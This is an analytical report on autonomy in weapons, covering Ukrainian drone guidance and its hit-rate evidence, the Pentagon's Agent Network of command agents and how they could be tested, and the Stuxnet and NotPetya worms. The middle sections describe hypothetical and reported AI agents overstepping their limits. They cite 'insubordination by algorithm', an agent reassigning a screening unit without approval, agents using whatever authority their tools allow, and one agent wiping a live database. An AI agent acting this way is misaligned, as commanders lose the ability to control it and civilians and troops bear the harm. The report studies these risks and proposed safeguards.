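The pilot decides whether the object is a military target and whether to attack it. The pilot is therefore in the loop until the drone locks on to the target, on the loop while the radio link lasts, and out of the loop once the link fails. Ukraine's government says that a human decides on every strike, which is true of the lock but doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

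The pilot is cut off for longer if the link fails farther from the target. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour crosses the last 300 metres in 9 seconds. If it locks on and loses its link a kilometre out, it flies without the pilot's control for 30 seconds. In that time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can drive 500 metres, far enough to leave an open road and enter a village.

The pilot can't switch to a better target in those seconds, or correct the software if it follows the wrong thing. The pilot also can't abort, which is the most serious loss because aborting is the only way to use information that arrives after the lock. The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 could have aborted its interceptor but probably had no reason to. A drone pilot may have a reason to abort, such as a child running towards the vehicle, but can't.

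Operators with a radio link can't always abort an attack either. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, so at the same speed an order to turn away could arrive too late in the last 70 to 100 metres. The software therefore removes an ability to abort that was already least reliable at the very end.

Locking on from further away helps against jammers but makes it harder for the pilot to choose the right target, which is the one decision the pilot still makes. CSIS reports that the range at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat. With the same camera and zoom, a vehicle at a kilometre takes up about a ninth or less of the image area it takes up at 300 metres. The drone also flies alone for longer after locking on. Guidance lets less experienced people attack, since they can learn to use it in a day or less. That training replaces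 flying skill, but it may not make a new pilot any better at telling an army truck from a civilian one.

### Where the hit rates come from

According to CSIS, guidance raised the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. CSIS doesn't describe a trial or a count of launches to support them, and companies that sell guidance benefit from high figures. CSIS also says that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, but a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold.

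The manual and guided hit rates may not measure the same thing. If pilots launch 100 guided drones, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 45 hit, the hit rate is 75% of locks but 45% of launches. If the manual figure includes drones lost on the way and the guided figure doesn't, the comparison exaggerates the gain. "Hit" is also a loose term, because operators expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", which might disable a tank without destroying it.

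The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) still repeated the 2025 figures in April 2026. The first large test under one set of rules came later that year. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that seven companies each had to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven passed, which required hitting the vehicle twice in up to three attempts.

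The result makes a true hit rate of 10–20% under those conditions very unlikely. A drone that hits 15% of the time would pass such a test about 6% of the time, so six passes out of seven would be extremely unlikely. But the test can't confirm a hit rate of 70–80%. A drone that hits 60% of the time would pass about 65% of the time, and if all seven companies had drones like that, there would be nearly a one in four chance of six or more passing. The ministry also didn't mention jamming, decoys or civilian traffic in its description.

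In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, Bohdan, a pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting, called it "still raw, unfinished tech" and said it struggled with moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. The ministry reports that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since January 2026, which shows that use is growing. It doesn't say how many drones missed, so the hit rate can't be calculated from this figure.

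### Drones that look for their own targets

Some drones may also choose what to attack. The Hornet is an attack drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes, a defence intelligence company, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said that Ukraine could launch hundreds towards a rough area and have AI direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If he is right, a person authorises an area and a kind of target in advance, as with the Harpy, and the drone picks the vehicle.

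Dmytro Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian soldier and former drone operator who now analyses lessons from combat for his regiment, gave Business Insider a more modest account. He said the Hornet uses a target lock to finish its attack if a steep dive breaks the satellite link, and that every system now on the battlefield keeps a human largely in the loop, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

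Events in October 2026 support Zhluktenko. UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained how restrictions on Starlink's operation* (2026) reports that on the night of 14 October, SpaceX limited the speed at which its military satellite terminals would work, and drones began losing their links. In tv3.lt's *Tai prilygsta branduoliniam smūgiui*, an officer whose unit flies Hornets said that all operations had stopped. Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* reports that other drones drifted until they crashed. If Hornets could reliably find targets alone, a lost link should not have grounded the unit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the unit also used the link for navigation, and commanders may not have wanted to send out drones they couldn't supervise.

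Other reports of drones choosing targets are official claims or plans. Ukraine said that in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route and armed their warheads when they detected targets. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, is working on drones that can search a zone and attack what they find. Its current software recognises infantry, trucks, tanks, and civilian cars and minivans, but recognising a car doesn't show whether soldiers are inside. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that finds and attacks targets entirely on its own, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

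### Drones needed per hit

If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability, the average number of drones per hit is one divided by the hit rate. That is 6.7 drones at a 15% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%. CSIS's interviewees gave similar figures of one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

In an invented example, a drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $100. If guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, the cost per hit falls from about $3,330 to $800. The module would break even at a hit rate of 18%. For a skilled pilot who already hits 40% of the time, a hit costs $1,250 without guidance, so the module would have to raise the rate to 48% to break even.

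Fewer misses should also mean less accidental harm. Suppose one miss in 100 harms a civilian. Suppose also that no guided drone has a radio link after it locks on to its target, and that in one guided hit out of 100, something then happens that would have made a pilot with a link abort.

| Invented example | No guidance, 15% hit | Guidance, 75% hit | Guidance, same number of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
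| Drones launched | 667 | 133 | 667 |
| Hits | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Misses | 567 | 33 | 167 |
| Misses that harm a civilian | 5.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Hits that a pilot would have aborted | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total harmful events | 5.7 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Cost | $333,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 |

For 100 hits, guidance cuts the harm by about three quarters. If the force launches as many drones as before, it destroys five times as many targets but causes slightly more harm in total. The increase in guided strikes suggests that Ukraine is using guidance to strike more, not only to save drones.

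The result also depends on where the strikes happen. On an empty road behind the front, a reason to abort may arise in far fewer than one attack in 100. In a town, it might arise in ten attacks in 100, and guidance would then cause more harm than it prevents by reducing misses, even for the same 100 hits. The example also counts every harmful event equally, although a drone that hits a crowded minibus does far more harm than one that injures a farmer in a field.

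### Errors after the lock

A drone's target lock can shift to the wrong object. The Institute for the Study of War reported on combat footage, published in January 2024, in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. That error was harmless, but the same fault near a bus queue could kill civilians. Decoys cause a different error, in which the pilot locks on to an inflatable tank and the software correctly tracks it.

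A target can also surrender. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to a force of only drones and ground robots, according to The Decoder. A pilot watching live video can see raised hands and steer the drone away, but guidance software that matches shapes will keep following the same soldier. No public description of the fielded systems mentions a function for recognising surrender.

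After a drone locks on to a vehicle, a civilian may come near it, or the vehicle may drive towards civilians. The software keeps following the vehicle regardless of who is nearby. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, told UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone's AI compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't "understand" the situation as an operator does.

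A jammed drone without guidance can also cause harm, because it may fall anywhere along its path and leave a live explosive for somebody to find. But most ground near the front is open, and nothing steers the drone towards people. A guided drone flies to a place where a vehicle or person recently was, so its errors are rarer but more likely to hit someone. Longer flights also widen the area where things can go wrong. Another expert told UNN that a system error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could turn a drone into a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

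Designers could partly restore the ability to abort by programming the drone to break off its attack when its view of the target no longer matches the image the pilot locked onto. If it broke off whenever it lost the link, Russian jamming could defeat every attack, but checking the image doesn't require a link. This check might have stopped the Lancet from hitting the debris. It would do little to protect a soldier who surrenders, since he still looks like the man the pilot chose, and a drone that breaks off its attack still has to land or crash somewhere.

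## Command assistants that draft orders and task sensors: the Pentagon's Agent Network

Ukrainian guidance software acts at the end of the kill chain, after a pilot has chosen a target, but AI agents that help run a headquarters could act before anyone has decided to attack. On 25 June 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched a set of such agents called Agent Network. According to the Department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

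That assurance covers only part of what a headquarters does. Staff officers also draft orders, send messages, point sensors and decide which units get support first. An agent that did any of this by itself could change what people and machines are doing before a commander approved anything.

### What the Department has announced

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office runs the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The companies involved include Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents. Officials expect the agents to recommend courses of action and speed up work that people now coordinate by hand across systems and teams, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. They plan to start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting",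 which probably means forecasting where targets will appear.

These descriptions don't make clear how much the agents do themselves. An agent could speed up coordination by writing a request for a staff officer to send, or by sending the request itself. The Department says commanders remain in charge of every decision, which suggests a human in the loop, but officials also describe people in "supervisory roles", which suggests a human on the loop. Both could be true if commanders approve the big decisions and agents handle smaller steps under supervision.

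The Department has not said that Agent Network drafts orders, sends messages, tasks sensors or changes priorities. The table includes these steps as inferences because they are ordinary headquarters work and other developers are designing agents for some of them.

| Step | Basis for linking it to Agent Network | Can somebody undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning intelligence and operational systems | Announced | Yes, except for time lost searching the wrong sources |
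| Presenting options | Announced | Yes, until a commander acts on one |
| Drafting an order | Inferred | Yes, until somebody signs it or starts to follow it |
| Sending a message to another unit | Inferred | Partly: a correction takes minutes, but the unit may have moved |
| Re-tasking a sensor | Inferred | Partly: the sensor can return, but what it missed or revealed is permanent |
| Changing a unit's priority | Inferred | Partly: restoring the entry takes seconds, but moving units back can take hours |

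Scanning and presenting options count as advice, though both involve choices. If a scan finds 400 vehicles and the agent shows the commander three, the agent has ruled out 397 that no person looked at. The Department could still truthfully say that the commander, not the agent, selected the target.

Some critics doubt that agents are reliable enough even for this. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues that an LLM can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it can't reliably solve problems that need more. This objection is weaker for agents, because they can hand a hard calculation, such as routes for 50 trucks, to an ordinary program, but it still applies where no such program exists.

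Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told the same outlet that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent wiped a live database. Agents may therefore be fast enough to be useful well before they are safe to run unsupervised.

### Drafts and messages

A draft order sets the default, even though it changes nothing outside the headquarters until an officer signs it. Suppose an agent drafts an order sending a reserve company north, and the commander has ten minutes to decide. Reading and signing the draft takes three minutes, but writing an order to send the company south would take forty. Unless the staff have already prepared an alternative, the commander can only choose between sending the company north and leaving it where it is.

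Drafting both orders would solve the time problem, but the agent would still have chosen the two options. With no chance to form a view beforehand, the commander might also favour whichever draft came first.

Military staffs often share unfinished plans so that the units below them can prepare. If the agent's draft appears in a shared system, a transport officer may start moving fuel north because of it, just as if headquarters had sent a message.

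A message can lead people to act without giving anyone new authority, because the recipients already have the power to respond. In 2003, a tactical director gave an order meant only as preparation, but it led a Patriot battery to fire because of a setting in another unit. An agent that sends routine notices could cause the same kind of accident, since it may not know what instructions a recipient is following.

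Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency that produced the vision models for the Pentagon's Maven system, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin transmitting "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commands, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. He said no human would take part in sending it. The plan covered one type of report, not orders, but a commander who reads that a missile launcher has moved may send aircraft to look for it.

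How much harm a wrong message does depends mostly on when somebody notices. Suppose an agent wrongly sends twelve supply trucks to meet a unit an hour's drive away. A radio call fixes the mistake if somebody notices within five minutes, but after an hour the trucks have arrived and need another hour to return. A correction must also reach everyone who received the message, including people who got it secondhand.

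### Sensors and priorities

*Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes a design for sensor-tasking agents outside Agent Network. These alerting agents are from Scale AI, which is also developing planning agents for the Pentagon. When a low-quality sensor picks up something unusual, the agent instantly tasks a better sensor to investigate. The paper is the company's own account and includes no trial results.

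Letting an assistant task sensors is attractive because a target may disappear while an officer is deciding whether to look at it. But a good camera can look at only one place at a time. Suppose an assistant has a drone watching a bridge and sends it away for five minutes whenever a ground sensor raises an alert. With six alerts an hour, nobody watches the bridge half the time. If five of the six alerts are false, 25 of those 30 minutes are spent on false alerts. Each decision to look away may be reasonable, but no person has decided that watching the bridge half the time is enough. An enemy who notices the pattern can set off the ground sensor and then send trucks across.

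Using a sensor can also show the enemy what its owner is looking for. Soldiers hiding in a wood who see a drone overhead can conclude that somebody suspects they are there, and they may leave even if the drone is called away. An enemy can locate a radar once it transmits. A satellite on its usual orbit reveals much less. Permission to re-task sensors could therefore depend on whether the enemy is likely to notice.

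A change of priority can have wider effects than a sensor task. Armies rank their units for scarce resources such as artillery support and repairs. If an agent moves a brigade from first to third place, the artillery may switch to supporting another brigade, and ammunition trucks and repair teams may go elsewhere too. Each of these changes is a sensible local response to the new ranking.

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that reorders priorities across several levels of command. A sound change based on new intelligence looks the same from outside as one caused by misreading the commander's intent. Lower headquarters then re-task their units, and the commander can no longer tell which assumptions lie behind the current priorities.

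Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, use the term "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system exceeding its commander's intent. They think it is fundamentally inappropriate for autonomous agents to be the main drivers of military command. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, takes nearly the opposite view. He wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, give them a clear intent and take responsibility for the risk. His experience comes from a hobby of running agents in his basement, which have bought underpriced computer hardware since 2023. A bad purchase costs him some money, so his success is weak evidence of how well agents would move military units.

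### The unit left unscreened

Richard and colleagues wrote eight short vignettes to show where testing could fail. In one, a system tracks every unit in a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. One proposal shifts a maintenance unit between support areas. The other, made an hour before the attack, reassigns the screening unit, which watches for the enemy to give the main attacking force early warning. This would leave the main force unscreened when it is most vulnerable.

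Testers can't try every possible move, so they often use equivalence partitioning, which means sorting cases into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and testing one case from each. Both moves here take a unit off one task and put it on another, so they end up in one class. If the testers happen to pick the maintenance unit, the system passes, and the result appears to cover the screening unit too.

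Adding classes would help only partly. Suppose a theatre has 40 units and the system can give each one any of 10 tasks at any hour of the day. That makes 9,600 single moves and about 45 million combinations of two moves. Testers who thought of screening could put units that protect others into their own class. They would still need to think of other special cases, such as the only unit able to build a bridge or the one guarding the fuel. Whether a move is dangerous also depends on the plan of attack, which is not part of the move.

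Random sampling would probably turn up some dangerous moves. If one move in 100 is dangerous, 300 random tests will include at least one dangerous move about 95% of the time. But the testers would have to recognise the danger. The screening unit exists, is available and can reach its new position, so a test that checked only those things would not flag the move.

Suppose the attack is due at 06:00 and the proposal appears at 05:00. An officer who knows the plan can reject the proposal with no harm done, but one with a long queue may see two routine transfers and approve both. If the system can issue the order itself, the unit drives off at 05:00 without any officer having approved the move.

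The unit needs about as long to return as it spent driving away, so its post stays empty for about twice the time it takes somebody to notice. If somebody notices at 05:20, the unit is back by 05:40, but an enemy patrol could have slipped in during the 40 minutes it was away. If nobody notices until 05:40, the unit returns at 06:20, and the commander must delay the attack or start it without a screen.

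Richard and colleagues add that the system uses whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander explicitly granted it. If the agent's software account can change the list of unit tasks, the agent can reassign units, even if the commander thinks of it as an adviser.

### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified the practices' assumptions about the system under test, found eight that agents weaken, and wrote a vignette for each.

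| What testers usually assume | How an agent weakens it | Vignette |
|---|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes | It puts together new actions as it goes | The unscreened unit |
| They know the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources | A naval system decides which sensors to query |
| The connected systems stay the same | Tools and other agents join later | An ally's system joins a coalition network, bringing its own rules of engagement |
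| Repeated tests sample a stable process | Each step affects the next | Two staffs pose the same problem and get different plans |
| Results hold until somebody changes the software | Its memory grows | A new watch officer inherits the system's inferences mixed with its observations |
| The goal stays fixed | It reorders its own priorities | The system that changes priorities across command levels |
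| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents interpret one another's output | Supply, strike and surveillance plans are each sound but assume different positions |
| A person can supervise it | It produces more than a person can check | Officers approve almost everything |

The vignettes are hypothetical, and Richard and colleagues tested none of them on a real or simulated system. They also relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already address some of these problems. The table is best read as a list of things to test.

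The naval system creates a difficulty for testers as well as officers. If testers jam its radar to measure how much worse it performs, it may switch to submarines' acoustic sensors. A worse picture of the sea could then result from the jamming or from the system's choice of replacement, and simply comparing jammed and unjammed runs can't separate the two. The system also decides which gaps in the picture need filling, so it won't search for a missing ship if it doesn't detect the gap. Testers could reduce both problems by repeating the runs, logging every query and comparing the picture with the ships' true positions in an exercise.

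In the approval vignette, each officer's workload depends on how fast the system produces recommendations, and staff numbers don't affect that rate. Officers therefore have the least time to intervene when operations are most intense. Approval rates are as hard to interpret as the rejection rates discussed for Maven. Richard and colleagues conclude that if officers approve nearly everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision.

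Some experimental evidence supports the claim that tests of a system's parts can understate how often the whole system fails. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two AI models, though each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked separately. The experiment tested a deliberate attack and involved no command system, so these rates can't be applied to a headquarters.

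The assumption that the connected systems stay the same looks especially weak for Agent Network, because officials want many units to share it. A Pentagon intelligence security official who is not directly involved in the project told Washington Technology that people across the department can build their own agents, and that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

### Limits, rules and logged rejections

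The Department has promised rigorous testing of Agent Network. Richard and colleagues think the public evidence can't support a claim as broad as "this agent is safe for command and control", and they propose narrower claims testers might be able to support.

One proposal is to trust an agent only for a stated role in a stated setting. In the theatre example, the agent might be allowed to move only maintenance and supply units within support areas, so it could move the maintenance unit but not reassign the screening unit. The idea comes from automated driving, where developers declare the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. Richard and colleagues warn that a battlefield is much harder to describe in advance, partly because an enemy will try to create conditions the developers did not declare.

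Nichols also wants to qualify agents task by task, because their abilities are uneven. He cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Success on a hard task is thus poor evidence that an agent can do an easy one.

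Another proposal is to put a rule-checking program between the agent and its tools. The program compares each action the agent attempts with a list of written rules and blocks any action that breaks one. A rule might forbid moving any screening unit within six hours of an attack without the commander's approval. That rule would block the move in the vignette, whatever reasoning had led to it.

The rule works only if the data are right. If a commander assigned the screening task by radio and nobody entered it, the program would let the unit go. Someone also has to think of the rule first. Richard and colleagues say the method suits specific limits better than broad goals. A goal like "support the main attack" is too vague for a program to check.

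Some researchers express such guarantees as probabilities because an LLM may not comply every time. An agent that keeps a rule 99.9% of the time and takes 10,000 actions a day will break it about ten times a day. That error rate could be acceptable for drafts that somebody will read, but probably not for orders that move units.

Testers should also examine the steps that led to an answer, since a plan can look sound even if it draws on the wrong database. Having another LLM read the long records of these steps would save time, but in one benchmark that Richard and colleagues cite, no LLM judge did well on every type of task.

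One recommendation for detecting routine approval is to record each rejection and the reason for it. The reasons may be more useful than the number of rejections. For example, if officers keep rejecting moves because the unit to be moved is protecting another, engineers can turn that reason into a rule.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar measures for Brazil's armed forces, including how often people override the agents and how long approval takes. The design has not been built. Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems would need a person's approval before it took effect.

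This safeguard is broader than a promise not to select or strike targets. It would cover the screening unit, which an agent could reassign without doing either. It would also slow the work, because much of what a headquarters does affects operations in some way, and hundreds of minor requests would risk approval fatigue.

### Other agents on trial

The US military is also trying out agents for supplies and transport. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the Iran war, technical experts worked beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment, and prototyped dozens of apps, some of them AI bots. The U.S. Marine Corps' *USMC GENAI WORKSHOP AGENDA* (2026), for a workshop in March, lists a talk on an agent for the Corps' logistics system.

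Supplies are a sensible place to start, since a wrong delivery usually wastes only time and fuel. But a supply request sets trucks moving, and an enemy who sees fuel and ammunition collecting in one place can guess where an attack will begin.

The Marine Corps is testing a more ambitious network of agents, which would help battalions and small units make decisions in heavy combat when they are short of resources and out of contact with higher command. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered the network in an October 2026 report on ten AI projects, as summarised in *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники* in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines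 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

If a battalion lost contact with higher command, its agent could not message distant headquarters or re-task their sensors, so most of its mistakes would stay within the battalion. But the agent's information would grow old, and the battalion's officers could not check its recommendations against a wider picture, just as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not. Nobody outside the battalion could see that the agent had gone wrong or switch it off, and in heavy fighting few officers inside it would have time to check.

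## Stuxnet and NotPetya: cyber weapons that ran without their operators

Unlike an agent cut off with a battalion, a cyber weapon inside an enemy's network has no friendly officers nearby who could switch it off, so its makers have to decide in advance what it may do. Stuxnet, which security companies discovered in 2010, and NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, were both worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Neither contained AI, so they show what can go wrong when software acts without a person directing it, separately from the faults of machine learning.

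### Stuxnet's wide spread and narrow damage

Stuxnet's target was almost certainly Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Enrichment plants separate uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges at very high speed. Stuxnet altered the code in the plant's industrial controllers so that some centrifuges spun too fast and broke. It also hid the altered code, so engineers who checked the code for a fault would not have found one.

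The computers that engineers used to program such controllers were probably not connected to the internet. The security company Symantec, which published an analysis of the worm in 2011, concluded that the makers had therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. They also gave it several ways to spread, including USB drives, so that it could reach those computers.

Stuxnet spread to many other computers on the way to its target. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. The count covers only machines that could contact the worm's control servers, so the true total was probably higher. Symantec used the copies it recovered to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

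*A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) describes why nearly all these machines escaped damage. Stuxnet looked for particular Siemens controllers attached to particular equipment. In one configuration, the equipment was an array of at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, from either an Iranian or a Finnish manufacturer. Without a match, the worm stayed inert. The machines' owners lost only the cost of removing it, but if cleaning each machine took an hour, 100,000 machines would keep 50 people busy for a year.

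Stuxnet also checked the date and would not install itself after 24 June 2012, which limited how long it could spread even if nobody could still reach it. Raymond and colleagues report that the worm was also meant to delete itself from a USB drive after three infections, and to delete itself after 21 days, but that neither function worked. Symantec, by contrast, describes the USB limit as one reason the worm spread slowly. If Raymond and colleagues are right, the failure also hurt the attackers, because the extra spread led to the worm's discovery.

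### NotPetya's path out of Ukraine

The attackers who released NotPetya took over the update mechanism of M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine, and sent the worm to the program's users. This account comes from an American indictment summarised in Dark Reading's *Russian Military Officers Unmasked, Indicted for High-Profile Cyberattack Campaigns*. The worm looked like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but it destroyed the data.

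In February 2018 Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya (DW), and the White House followed within hours, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" (Sobczak, 2018, *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia*). Two years later, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too (Fortune, 2018). That is a weak defence, because a worm that doesn't check its location can easily infect computers in its makers' own country.

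Estimates of NotPetya's worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop. The indictment attributes nearly $1 billion in losses to three victims, which are the delivery company TNT Express, a large American drug maker, and Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with about 80 affected medical facilities. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, which brings the total for these four to at most about $1.3 billion. The remaining victims, which number in the hundreds according to the indictment, would have to have lost nearly $9 billion for the total to reach $10 billion.

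ESET, a security company, estimated that 80% of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Antivirus companies see infections more easily than financial losses, so the figure may describe infected computers. Either way, NotPetya mostly hit the country it was aimed at, but the other 20% was enough to disrupt companies on several continents.

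Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had to reinstall 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications after NotPetya and did so in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. That is about 200 machines an hour, day and night. According to CIO Dive, he also said such a job would normally take at least six months and that Maersk's volume fell by only 20% while it worked essentially without computers. Snabe was describing his own company's performance to an audience at Davos, so his account may be flattering.

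### Limits set before release

Stuxnet checked each machine for its target just before doing any damage. NotPetya's makers targeted it mainly through their choice of entry point, the Ukrainian accounting software M.E.Doc, which didn't limit how far the worm spread. A foreign company might run M.E.Doc on one computer in its Kyiv office, and from there the worm could reach the company's offices on other continents through its network.

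Raymond and colleagues, from West Point, US Cyber Command and a security company, surveyed 18 pieces of malicious software from 1982 to 2012 and divided their controls into two main types. With an active control, an outside person decides what the software does next. With a passive control, the software observes its surroundings and follows rules already in its code, so people authorise its actions entirely in advance.

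These controls depend on what their designers know and how well they test them. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris wrote a worm with a check to stop it from infecting the same computer twice. He programmed it to skip the check one time in seven so that it would be harder to remove. He had misjudged how fast it would spread, and it slowed much of the network that preceded the internet. Stuxnet's target check needed far more preparation. Symantec supposed that Stuxnet's makers had obtained the plant's design documents and built a replica to test the code, and that five to ten core developers had worked for about six months.

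Active controls need a connection, and Stuxnet had a limited one. Copies that could reach the internet contacted control servers, where the operators could provide new versions, and copies on the same local network passed updates to each other. But the operators could not have counted on reaching a copy beside the centrifuges. On 22 August 2010 Symantec stopped seeing new infections in Iran, probably because Iran had blocked connections to the control servers. A defender who blocks a weapon's control connection to protect a network may also prevent the operators from ordering it to stop.

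When operators can still reach their malware, a stop order can work very well. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which the United States attributed to Russia, intruders got into thousands of American companies and organisations through tampered software. Lawfare reports that they then sent a kill switch to 99% of their potential victims, permanently closing their way in. The intruders had good reason to do this because spies want to avoid attention, and they had not yet destroyed anything.

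NotPetya's makers could have required human approval before the worm wiped anything. At least some infected computers were online, so the worm could have reported each organisation it entered and waited for a decision. If each decision took ten minutes, six people could have decided on 300 organisations in about eight hours. The attackers would have lost the advantage of surprise by waiting, because a victim who noticed the worm could have warned the others. Stuxnet's makers did not have this option at Natanz, where a request for approval might never have got out.

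NotPetya's makers may have wanted the worm to spread, or not minded, so the comparison does not prove that they were careless. The indictment alleges that they celebrated afterwards, which suggests the result did not dismay them. Technical limits help only people who want to limit the damage. Stuxnet's makers had a selfish reason to do so, because damage elsewhere would have drawn attention to a secret operation.

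### What "irreversible" means on a network

Cyber attacks have a reputation for being easier to undo than bombing, but this depends on what they do.

| Effect | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Wiped data, with good backups | A single server that staff restore overnight | Some hours of work |
| Wiped data across a whole company | Maersk in 2017 | Ten days of rebuilding and $250–300 million |
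| Destroyed equipment | Centrifuges at Natanz | Building or buying replacements |
| Copied data | Files that spies take from a ministry | Nothing can take them back, though the owner can change passwords and plans |

The damage from a cyber weapon depends as much on the victim's preparations as on the weapon. The same worm can disrupt one company for a weekend and destroy another's only records, depending on whether they kept backups it couldn't reach. An officer asked to approve an attack on a network may therefore not know whether its effects are reversible. Restoring the data also doesn't undo the harm caused while it was unavailable. A hospital can recover its computers within a week, but a patient whose treatment was delayed may be permanently harmed.

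Rowe's *War Crimes from Cyber-Weapons* considers limiting harm through more precise targeting and reversible attacks. An attacker could, for example, encrypt an enemy's files and hand over the key when the fighting ends. But victims can't easily tell such an attack from a destructive one, as with NotPetya, which looked reversible but destroyed the data.

Unlike a missile, which is destroyed when it explodes, a cyber weapon can also leave copies of itself behind. Anyone who finds a copy can study it and reuse the flaws it exploits, even if its makers have switched the weapon off. Raymond and colleagues suggest encrypting such software so that outsiders can't analyse it. This may delay reuse, but it also makes it harder for other countries to defend themselves.

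### Compared with a missile

Many missiles can't be recalled after launch either. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab did irreversible harm in one place, within moments. But each missile explodes only once, so even if a planner chooses the wrong target, they know roughly how far the blast will reach.

A worm has no such built-in limit. The formula for wrong effects given earlier assumes a steady pace, but a worm speeds up as it spreads. If each infected computer infects two more every hour, one infection becomes 243 after five hours and 59,049 after ten, so taking ten hours to stop the worm instead of five multiplies the harm by 243. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines, but acting in the early hours still matters much more than it does with a system that works at a constant pace.

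A worm usually breaks things that people can replace. Acton (2017), in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*, argues that cyber weapons are likely to cause fewer civilian casualties than even the most careful physical attack. He adds that this may lower the threshold for using them. A force that launches ten cyber attacks where it would have launched one missile may not reduce the total harm.

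An article in War on the Rocks suggests that people may exaggerate the unintended consequences of cyber attacks, and that the effects may be temporary. Maersk's ten-day recovery supports the idea that the effects are temporary, at least for a rich company with thousands of staff to put to work. But Maersk was a shipping line with no part in the war, and its loss of $250 million or more doesn't support the idea that unintended consequences are exaggerated.

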